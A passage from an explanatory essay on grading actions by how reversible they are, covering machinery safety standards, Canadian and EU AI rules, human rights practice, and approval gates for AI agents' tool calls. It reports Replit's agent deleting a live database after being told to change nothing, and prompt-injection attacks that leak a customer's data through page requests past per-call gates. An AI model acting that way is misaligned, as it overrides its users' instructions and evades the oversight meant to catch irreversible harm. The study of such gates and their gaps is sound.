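| Normally heals | Rare or brief | Hardly any | b | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Normally heals | Frequent or long | Some | b | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Normally heals | Frequent or long | Hardly any | c | 3 per million hours |
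| Permanent or fatal | Rare or brief | Some | c | 3 per million hours |
| Permanent or fatal | Rare or brief | Hardly any | d | 1 per million hours |
| Permanent or fatal | Frequent or long | Some | d | 1 per million hours |
| Permanent or fatal | Frequent or long | Hardly any | e | 1 per 10 million hours |

Suppose a robot arm packs jars, and about once an hour a worker opens a gate and reaches in for a minute to clear a jam. If the switch on the gate fails, the arm could crush the worker's fingers, which may never recover. The exposure counts as rare under the standard's suggested limits, because the worker reaches in less than once every 15 minutes and for less than a twentieth of the working time. The arm moves at one meter per second, so the worker has hardly any chance of dodging it. The switch therefore needs level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years of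 continuous operation. If the factory replaced the arm with a padded one that could only bruise somebody, level b would be enough, and the limit on the rate of dangerous failures would be ten times as high.

Whether an injury heals matters more than how often people are exposed to the hazard or whether they can escape it. A permanent injury raises the required level by two steps, while more exposure or less chance of escape raises it by one. Exposure and escape together can therefore make up for a difference in permanence. A hazard that can only bruise people needs level c if they are often near it and can't avoid it, and so does a hazard that could sever a finger if people rarely go near it and can usually pull away.

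The standard measures an injury's severity by its permanence. Its first category is for "slight" injuries, which normally heal, and its second is for "serious" ones, which normally don't. A broken wrist fits neither category well, because it usually heals but few people would call it slight. A lost finger and a death also fall in the same category, so the categories capture only part of how bad an injury is.

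The required level applies to the switch, not to whatever controls the arm. If an AI moves the arm at the wrong moment, a working switch still stops the arm when the gate is open. As far as injuries at the gate are concerned, a factory can therefore let an AI it barely trusts run the arm, though the switch won't stop the AI from smashing the jars.

It would be very hard to show that the AI itself met level d. Testing alone would require about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per million hours. Designers of switches avoid such long tests by calculating the rate from data on the components and from the backup circuits they add, but nobody has comparable data on the parts of a language model.

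### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has used reversibility to grade decisions that involve no machinery at all, such as whether somebody receives a benefit or may enter the country. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make such decisions or help officials make them. The Secretariat sets administrative rules for other federal departments. Before a department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. In the version in force in April 2024, the levels had these descriptions and consequences:

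| Level | Typical impacts | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | Nobody |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | Nobody |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

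This seems to write into government policy the view that reversibility should set the level of trust. In May 2024, an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the page explaining the questionnaire, described reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguished the levels.

But officials set a system's level by answering 51 questions about risk, not just by asking how reversible a decision was. The level depended on the system's percentage of the 126 available points. The questions about impact covered reversibility and duration, along with matters such as rights, health and economic interests. Together they were worth at most 42 points, or 33%, and Level III started at 51%. A system with the worst possible score on every impact question would still have been at Level II unless it scored enough points elsewhere, for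 example for using sensitive data.

In its fourth review of the directive, which began in summer 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed new descriptions of the levels. It wanted them to "more accurately reflect the assessment areas" in the questionnaire (*4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). The draft wording in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept "irreversible and perpetual" for Level IV. It also added two considerations to every level, the context in which the system operates and the risk from the data it uses.

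Consultation on the draft ended on January 8, 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page about the review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. The current version of the questionnaire's own page, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, is dated May 28, 2026, and includes the change. It defines the levels by overall impact, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and adds that they also vary with duration, reversibility, context and data.

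The old description had never matched the scoring, so the government had not tested grading decisions by reversibility alone. The review brought the description and the scoring closer together. The assessment now has 65 risk questions worth 169 points. The impact group accounts for at most 52 of those points (31%), and the questions about data account for 55.

A points system can combine reversibility with other criteria, but the total can also hide it. Departments that earn at least 80% of the points available for safeguards may deduct 15% from their risk score. For example, the deduction would reduce a system's score from 95 points (56%) to about 81 (48%), moving it from Level III to Level II. Under both the 2024 directive and the draft changes, a system at Level II can decide without a person. The lower level may be reasonable if the department earned its points partly for a good appeals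 process, since appeals make wrong decisions easier to correct. But the department also earns points for consulting experts and keeping audit trails, which may prevent some mistakes but don't help anyone whose loss is already permanent.

The instructions also tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. So if nobody knows whether people can recover from a wrong decision, that question gets the score meant for the least risk. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer, and would give departments a reason to find out.

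### Products and listed uses in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has two main ways of classifying an AI system as "high-risk", which subjects it to strict requirements. The first applies to products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. If such a product needs an outside safety assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is the product itself or a component that affects the product's safety. The second is a list of uses, including hiring, border control and identifying people by their faces.

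The two routes roughly separate physical systems from digital ones. Most of the products are physical objects, and most of the listed uses are decisions about people. But a medical device can consist entirely of software, and the list includes AI that helps keep water and electricity supplies safe. The same core requirements were written for both routes, so neither is more lenient by design.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act from July 27, 2026, so that most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines such as factory robots. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the Act and apply by August 2, 2028. Robots and hiring programs will therefore fall under different laws that aim at the same level of protection.

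The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates reflect how long preparation takes, so the later date for products doesn't mean that physical systems need less caution. Existing safety law continues to cover those products in the meantime.

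Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if that use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, including how easily the outcome can be reversed, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether a person can override the system, whether people can opt out, and how much good the system does. The criteria do not include whether the system acts physically.

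Under Article 7(2)(i), another factor is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

The exception covers exactly the kinds of harm that can put a use on the list, so a company that wants to keep its system off the list can't argue that such harm is easy to undo. Suppose an AI rejects a job applicant because she is a woman, and the employer notices within the hour and invites her to an interview. The Commission still can't treat the discrimination as easily reversible. The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list.

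The exception also appears to conflict with the machinery standard. ISO 13849-1 classes a bruise as a reversible injury and allows a less reliable switch, but under Article 7 a bruise is an adverse effect on health, so it can't count as easily reversible. The two rules have different purposes, though. The standard sets how reliable one part of one machine must be, and a designer can predict the likely injury fairly well. The Commission decides whether a whole category of AI needs regulating, often without knowing which systems companies will build or whom they will harm.

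A fixed answer stops anyone from escaping regulation by making optimistic claims about how easily people will recover. But it also means the criterion can't separate uses whose harms are easy to correct from those whose harms last for life. For that, the Commission has to rely on the other criteria, particularly the intensity of the harm.

### Whether a company can put things right

Human rights practice treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, whereas Article 7 gives a fixed answer. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". The UN human rights office explains irremediable character as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to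 the one they were in before the harm. Compensation can therefore be enough if it leaves them as well off as before.

Severity here includes how difficult a harm is to put right, and one part of severity can be enough by itself to make a harm severe. Suppose a housing company's AI charges 500 tenants $20 too much each, and has one family evicted by confusing them with somebody else. The overcharge affects far more people, but the eviction is more severe. Each overcharged tenant gets the money back and has lost very little. The company can apologize to the family and pay them, but it may not be able to return their old apartment if someone else has moved in, or give the children back the months they spent at another school.

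Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make irremediable. If the eviction in the example is due on Friday, the company should stop it before correcting the rent, because the recovery window for the eviction is about to close, while the company can refund the tenants just as well next week.

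The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, applies these ideas in HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in 2024, and governments can choose whether to use it. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood of a possible harm. Likelihood is separate from the other three, much as the chance of error is separate from the loss when calculating how much trust an action demands.

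The method applies equally to a robot in a care home and a program that allocates care home places. It can't provide a formula everyone would accept for weighing a small permanent harm to many people against a serious but temporary harm to a few. Assessors have to explain their judgment, and the people affected may reasonably disagree with it.

### When deleting data counts as damage

Lawyers who specialize in the law of war have argued for years about whether purely digital harm is damage. The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, such as homes and hospitals, and limits the incidental damage that an attack on a military target may do to them. To apply these rules to hacking, lawyers must decide which operations count as attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of legal experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill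 people, or to damage or destroy objects.

The experts disagreed about what counts as damage to an object. Most thought that disabling a device counts if someone has to replace physical parts to make it work again. Some of these experts would also count cases in which someone has to reinstall the operating system or essential data. A few would count any case in which the device stops working, regardless of how it is restored.

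Suppose that, in a war, one side deliberately crashes civilian computers as CrowdStrike's faulty file did by accident. On the first view, the crash alone is not damage, because a technician can repair each machine by deleting a file, without replacing parts. On the broadest view, it is damage as soon as the machines stop working. The middle view leaves room for argument, because deleting a file is a smaller repair than reinstalling a system. The first view depends on the kind of repair needed, not on how long the owner goes without the machine or what happens in the meantime.

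In 2019, France's defense ministry took the broad position that an operation counts as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, whether the effect is permanent or temporary. A temporary or reversible effect counts only if the other side has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network.

The experts also disagreed about deleting data. A majority thought that data is not an "object" under current law, because nobody can see or touch it. On that view, an army that erased a country's only copy of its civilian tax records would not have damaged an object unless the deletion also disabled equipment in a way that counted as damage. Breaking a window in the tax office would be damage, even if the window could be replaced the next day. The majority's view therefore gives more weight to whether the harm is physical than to whether it can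 be reversed. A minority would have protected essential civilian data, because they thought the severity of the consequences mattered more than the form of the harm.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of war, also favors wider protection. In a 2019 position paper, it argued that an operation designed to disable a computer is an attack whether the attacker uses a bomb or a program. It also argued that civilian records shouldn't lose protection because governments now keep them as data instead of on paper. Losing the records does the same harm in either form, as with the novelist's only manuscript.

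## Grading the actions of AI agents by reversibility

Laws and standards mostly grade a whole machine or a whole use of AI, and each assessment can take weeks. Software that supervises an agent has to grade every tool call before it runs, and a single task may involve dozens of calls. Several schemes published in 2026 base the grade on how well someone could undo the call.

### From a tool call to a decision

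Suppose an agent is about to overwrite a price list. A typical scheme handles the call in four steps:

1. The software looks up the tool in a register, which gives each tool a level based on the worst effect it can have.
2. It reads the call's arguments, meaning the details the agent has filled in. These may show that the call is milder than the worst case, for example because the agent only wants a preview of the edit.
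3. It checks whether there is a saved copy of the old price list that the agent could restore.
4. It lets the call run, lets it run and notifies a person, asks a person first, or refuses.

Waghmare and Sufi published their scheme, Reversibility Classes, in November 2026. It has five levels:

| Level | What someone could undo | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
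| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. This level also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
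| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it, as with disclosed information or unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone |

A person can still authorize an R4 call. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested is simpler than the table. It asks for approval at R2 and above, and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permission settings. It treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4, and grades a call with several effects by the least reversible one.

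An action counts as R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of old values meets only the first condition. The overwritten price list stopped meeting the third when the salesperson quoted one of its prices to a customer.

The scheme puts changes to physical state at R3, along with changes to access rights and passwords, even when they are easy to undo. Under the suggested policy, a robot would need a person's consent every time it put a box on a shelf, while a software agent could edit a backed-up private file and report it afterwards. So although the scheme grades actions by reversibility, it still treats physical changes as hard to undo.

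An owner can overturn that presumption by recording a reason for a lower level, such as the robot being able to put the box back by itself, but no reason can lower the level of a disclosure. The scheme therefore treats publishing a message as less reversible than most physical actions, though a robot that burned the only copy of a manuscript would also be at R4. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 includes both actions that need a person's help to undo and whole categories of action, such as changes to access. The same criticism applies to its treatment of physical changes.

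### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. AI helped draft the labels. They put 62.1% of the tools at R0, 5.8% at R1, 3.4% at R2, 7.3% at R3 and 21.5% at R4. Most of the tools change nothing, but more than half of the 203 that change something can have an irreversible effect.

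To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the register, 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi had co-written the study and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. The AI also made mistakes, such as proposing R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

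The disagreements would have a large effect on approvals. The sample contained 65 tools listed in the register at R0 or R1, the levels that don't require approval. Sufi rated 36 of them R2 or higher, and moved only 2 of the other 83 down to R0 or R1. The sample overstates the problem because it included every R1 tool. But if the same rates held across the whole register, about a quarter of the tools that skip approval would need it.

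Part of the gap arises because the register grades a change only by how easily someone could undo it, without counting any notifications it sends. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar could count as restorable, even though everyone invited has received an email about it. A reviewer who counts the email would choose a higher level.

A company could instead rely on the makers of the tools, who can use MCP to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to reach the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi derived levels from these hints for 481 tools and compared them with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of these the difference changed whether the gate would require confirmation. MCP has no hint for compensation, so levels derived from the hints can't include R2.

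The software applied its rules correctly in all 738 checks that Waghmare and Sufi ran. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right.

### When restoring the old state erases new work

Even a correct reversibility label can go out of date, because other people keep working after the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, and in some tests somebody else then edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the later edit every time. A more cautious rule, which restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since, always protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place.

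The best method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other one. When they were on the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

Git, a program that programmers use to record successive versions of a project, had a similar problem. The agent saved a version, and then a contributor saved another. The agent's undo command removed the latest version from the record, which was the contributor's, and left the agent's in place. In a test with a database, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table erased that row but returned the database to exactly how it had looked before the agent acted. This would pass as a perfect reversal in a test that only compares the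 final state with the starting one.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that the register doesn't record. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, and text that the page had saved after every change survived in all three. The register assigns a single level, R3, to closing a tab, which is too strict for some of these cases and arguably too lenient for others.

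The researchers chose these tests to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results show some ways undoing can fail but not how often. The results also suggest that an owner should test the undo command after somebody else has changed the same file or table, as well as on an untouched copy.

### Searching for a way back

A register records in advance how reversible each tool is. POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, instead looks for a way to undo the particular call. An expert first describes how each tool can be reversed, if at all. A tool may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under certain conditions, or a compensating step that loses something, such as a cancellation fee. POLAR treats a tool as irreversible if it uses something up for good or affects something outside the system.

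When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the current state of the database and assembles a sequence of steps that should undo the change. It then scores each step. A compensating step scores

w × (1 − loss),

where w is the expert's confidence in the description and the loss is a share between 0 and 1. With a confidence of 0.9, a loss of 10% gives a score of 0.81 and a loss of 15% gives about 0.77. Since a sequence scores only as much as its worst step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, it would allow the cancellation with the smaller loss and block the other.

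Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Six models, most of them small, attempted the tasks with and without it. POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Qwen3-8B's score on the airline tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.46, while gpt-oss-120B's score on the retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

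In retail, POLAR most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods. Customers may well have asked for these, and Kang and colleagues think refusing them is a plausible reason for the lower scores. Because customers can want an action that is irreversible, asking them to confirm would make more sense than refusing. POLAR has a setting that does this, but the surviving records are too incomplete to show how well it worked.

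The airline results are hard to interpret as well. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR restricted to exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, about as much as the full version did (0.080). The full version's gain may therefore have come only from stopping a weak model from making changes, and not from the search for undo sequences. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody ran the undo sequences to see whether they worked.

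### Undoing only what conflicts

Labels can also help after an agent has acted. In *Revisable by Design* (April 2026), Zhai and colleagues use them to decide how much work to undo when a user changes an instruction halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and irreversible ones. If an action conflicts with the new instruction, its class determines how hard it is to adapt. The agent can abandon an action that changed nothing without undoing any work, but if the action was irreversible, the agent can no longer fully meet the new request.

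The method finds the agent's earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes what it can from there on, and makes a new plan. Suppose a user switches from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has researched dates, drafted a guest list and booked a restaurant. The agent cancels the booking and keeps the dates and the guest list.

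Zhai and colleagues compared this method with four alternatives in 1,008 runs, using the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as arranging a trip. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| What the agent did about the change | Average quality | Finished steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undid its work from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
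| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Undoing work from the earliest conflict was about as good as starting again and threw away 14.6 times fewer steps. It didn't save computation, because the model processed about 17% more text than when it started again. The method also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its advantage over undoing nothing shrank from 0.33 points to 0.03.

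Users who change their minds and users who discover a mistake need much the same thing from an agent, which is the ability to undo one step without disturbing the others. If the agent can do this for a booking in a twelve-step task, a mistake in the booking does less harm, so the booking requires less trust.

### What agents do in practice

These experiments use simulated tasks or small test systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

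The 0.8% figure is consistent with the 21.5% in Waghmare and Sufi's register, because they counted tools and Anthropic counted calls. An agent may read and edit files a hundred times for every message it sends. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where long runs of small edits are common. Even at 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

Claude also scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8. Autonomously trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2, although the trading agents acted much more independently.

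Severity explains these scores better than whether an action is physical or digital, so they are not clear support for treating physical actions more strictly. The scale measures how much harm could follow if something went wrong, and sodium reacts violently with water. This helps explain why the container scored higher than a completed trade, even though the container can go back on its shelf and the trade is hard to reverse. Some digital actions also scored high. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and hiding code that steals access keys averaged 6.0, well above the chemicals.

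Claude produced all these labels without fixed criteria for each score, and the researchers treat the scores as comparisons rather than measurements. Claude often couldn't tell whether an action had real effects. A trade may have been simulated, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The researchers checked the labels against internal data where they could, but for privacy reasons they couldn't read the customers' data themselves. The scores therefore reflect how one model ranks actions from their context, and can't be used to determine how often harm occurred or whether anyone could have undone it.

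The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is especially sensitive to labeling errors because such actions are rare. If Claude had wrongly labeled just 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up more than 60% of the calls labeled irreversible. If it had instead missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other errors, the true share would be 1.6%. Either way, irreversible actions would be a small minority, which affects how many of them a person could review.

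### Rules for companies and rules for models

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies that build agents to grade actions by both impact and reversibility. Under AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run without review, and medium-risk ones run while the operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Either condition is enough, so cutting a hospital's power would need approval even though someone could restore it. A strict reading would also require approval for a trivial thank-you email, because it can't be unsent.

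AWS also recommends a time limit on each request, after which an unanswered request should go to another reviewer or the system should fall back on a safe default. The default needs as much thought as the tiers, because doing nothing is sometimes the more dangerous choice, as with the warehouse fire alarm.

AI developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that an agent should fill in missing details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* also called for checking with the user when their intent was unclear.

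On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. One of the five values is harm minimization, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A difficult case involving deletion might be one where a user asks an agent to clear out a folder called "old stuff" that turns out to contain a signed contract.

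Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists the reversibility of a harm among the factors Claude should weigh. It also advises particular caution just before a destructive action, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Such rules can cover situations that no register lists, but they work only if the model follows them. Replit's agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. A gate outside the model would have stopped the deletion whatever the model decided, if the register had labelled the action correctly and the agent had no other way to delete the database.

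### Approvals nobody reads

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and its owner can spend an hour reviewing them. The owner would have 3.6 seconds per call to review them all, but seven and a half minutes per call to review only the 0.8% that Claude labeled irreversible.

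Grading by reversibility doesn't always produce so few requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how many requests their gate would have triggered. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have triggered 1,904, or about one for every five calls. At that rate, the owner in the example would have about 17 seconds for each request. A simple rule that triggers a request before any change, however easy to undo, would have produced 1,895.

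So the five-level scheme would have interrupted people slightly more often than the crude one. In each of the 1,112 customer-service runs, the two would have required the same number of approvals, presumably because nearly every change there was at R2 or higher. A five-level scheme can reduce approvals only if many changes are at R1, where the agent can restore the earlier state by itself.

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues against rules that would require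 a person to approve every action.

Monitoring an agent and interrupting it when necessary is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which a programmer can usually reverse. It doesn't work for an action that becomes irreversible immediately. A user who interrupts an agent a minute after it has wired money to a stranger may prevent a second payment but not the first. The shift towards monitoring therefore makes it more important to separate the few irreversible actions from the rest, because a person still has to review the irreversible ones beforehand.

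### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

A scheme that grades each call separately can miss harm from a combination of calls. Suppose an agent reads a customer's record and then opens a webpage. Neither step changes anything, so both look like R0. But the requested address can contain text, so the page request can send the customer's details to whoever runs the website.

Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send information to a destination the owner hasn't approved moves up to R4. The other 949 runs in the replay contained planted instructions meant to make the agent serve an attacker. In 29 of them, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have asked about that action in all 29 runs, and the plain rule in 18.

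All 11 additional cases depended on treating a page request as a way for information to leak. When the researchers counted page requests as ordinary reading, the gate did no better than the plain rule. Those 11 cases may well be worth nine extra approval requests in the ordinary runs. But the gate would only have asked for approval, and a person who approved without reading would have let the attack through.

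POLAR's scoring can't detect this kind of harm. A sequence of only reversible steps passes, even if together they do something nobody can undo. The hospital agent that cuts its reserves by 1% a day would pass too. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% has a related gap, because the researchers could examine only individual calls, not the longer sequences they belonged to.

### Making actions reversible

Schemes for grading actions usually treat an agent's tools as fixed. Zhai and colleagues point out that the tools determine how hard an action is to undo, so the way to make undoing easier is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function or making actions reversible by default. Often the easiest change is to add a delay before the action takes effect, like Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion.

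Another method is staging, in which the agent works on a separate copy and a person decides when to make the result live. Suppose an agent has to update 200 prices. If a manager spends 30 seconds approving each change, the job takes her 100 minutes. If the agent changes a copy of the list instead, she can review all the changes together in perhaps ten minutes and publish the new list with one click. Publishing is the only step that is hard to reverse, and it comes last, so she can correct any mistake she finds before anyone outside sees it. One wrong price among 200 is still easy to miss, though.

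The agent can also save a copy of whatever it is about to change. This has a large advantage over an approval gate, because people spend time only on restoring the copy after a mistake instead of on approving every action. If checking an edit takes one minute and restoring a file takes 20, relying on copies takes less of people's time as long as fewer than 5% of the edits are wrong. This assumes that somebody notices each mistake before it does harm and before later edits make the file harder to restore.

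In Reversibility Classes, a saved copy can lower a call to R1, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If saving fails, the call keeps its original level. A copy of a private file can't justify a lower level for a payment or a disclosure, because restoring the file wouldn't undo either.

These conditions are so strict that saving copies made almost no difference in the replay. The recorded runs contained 59 calls that added text to a file, and 15 of them qualified. Waghmare and Sufi could restore all 15 files exactly in simulation, but 14 of those calls were in runs with planted instructions. In the ordinary runs, saved copies would have reduced requests from 1,904 to 1,903. Agents that mostly edit their owner's files would presumably benefit much more than agents that handle bookings and orders.

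Owners can also make physical actions easier to undo. LEASH's pause before a gripper opens gives the system a last chance to stop, and the shelf below the table's edge catches what the robot arm drops. Staging works with objects too. Suppose the robot that tidies the novelist's study puts unwanted paper in a box by the door and shreds it only after a week. If the novelist checks the box before then, she can recover a manuscript thrown out by mistake, so the robot would need far less trust than one that puts paper straight into the shredder.
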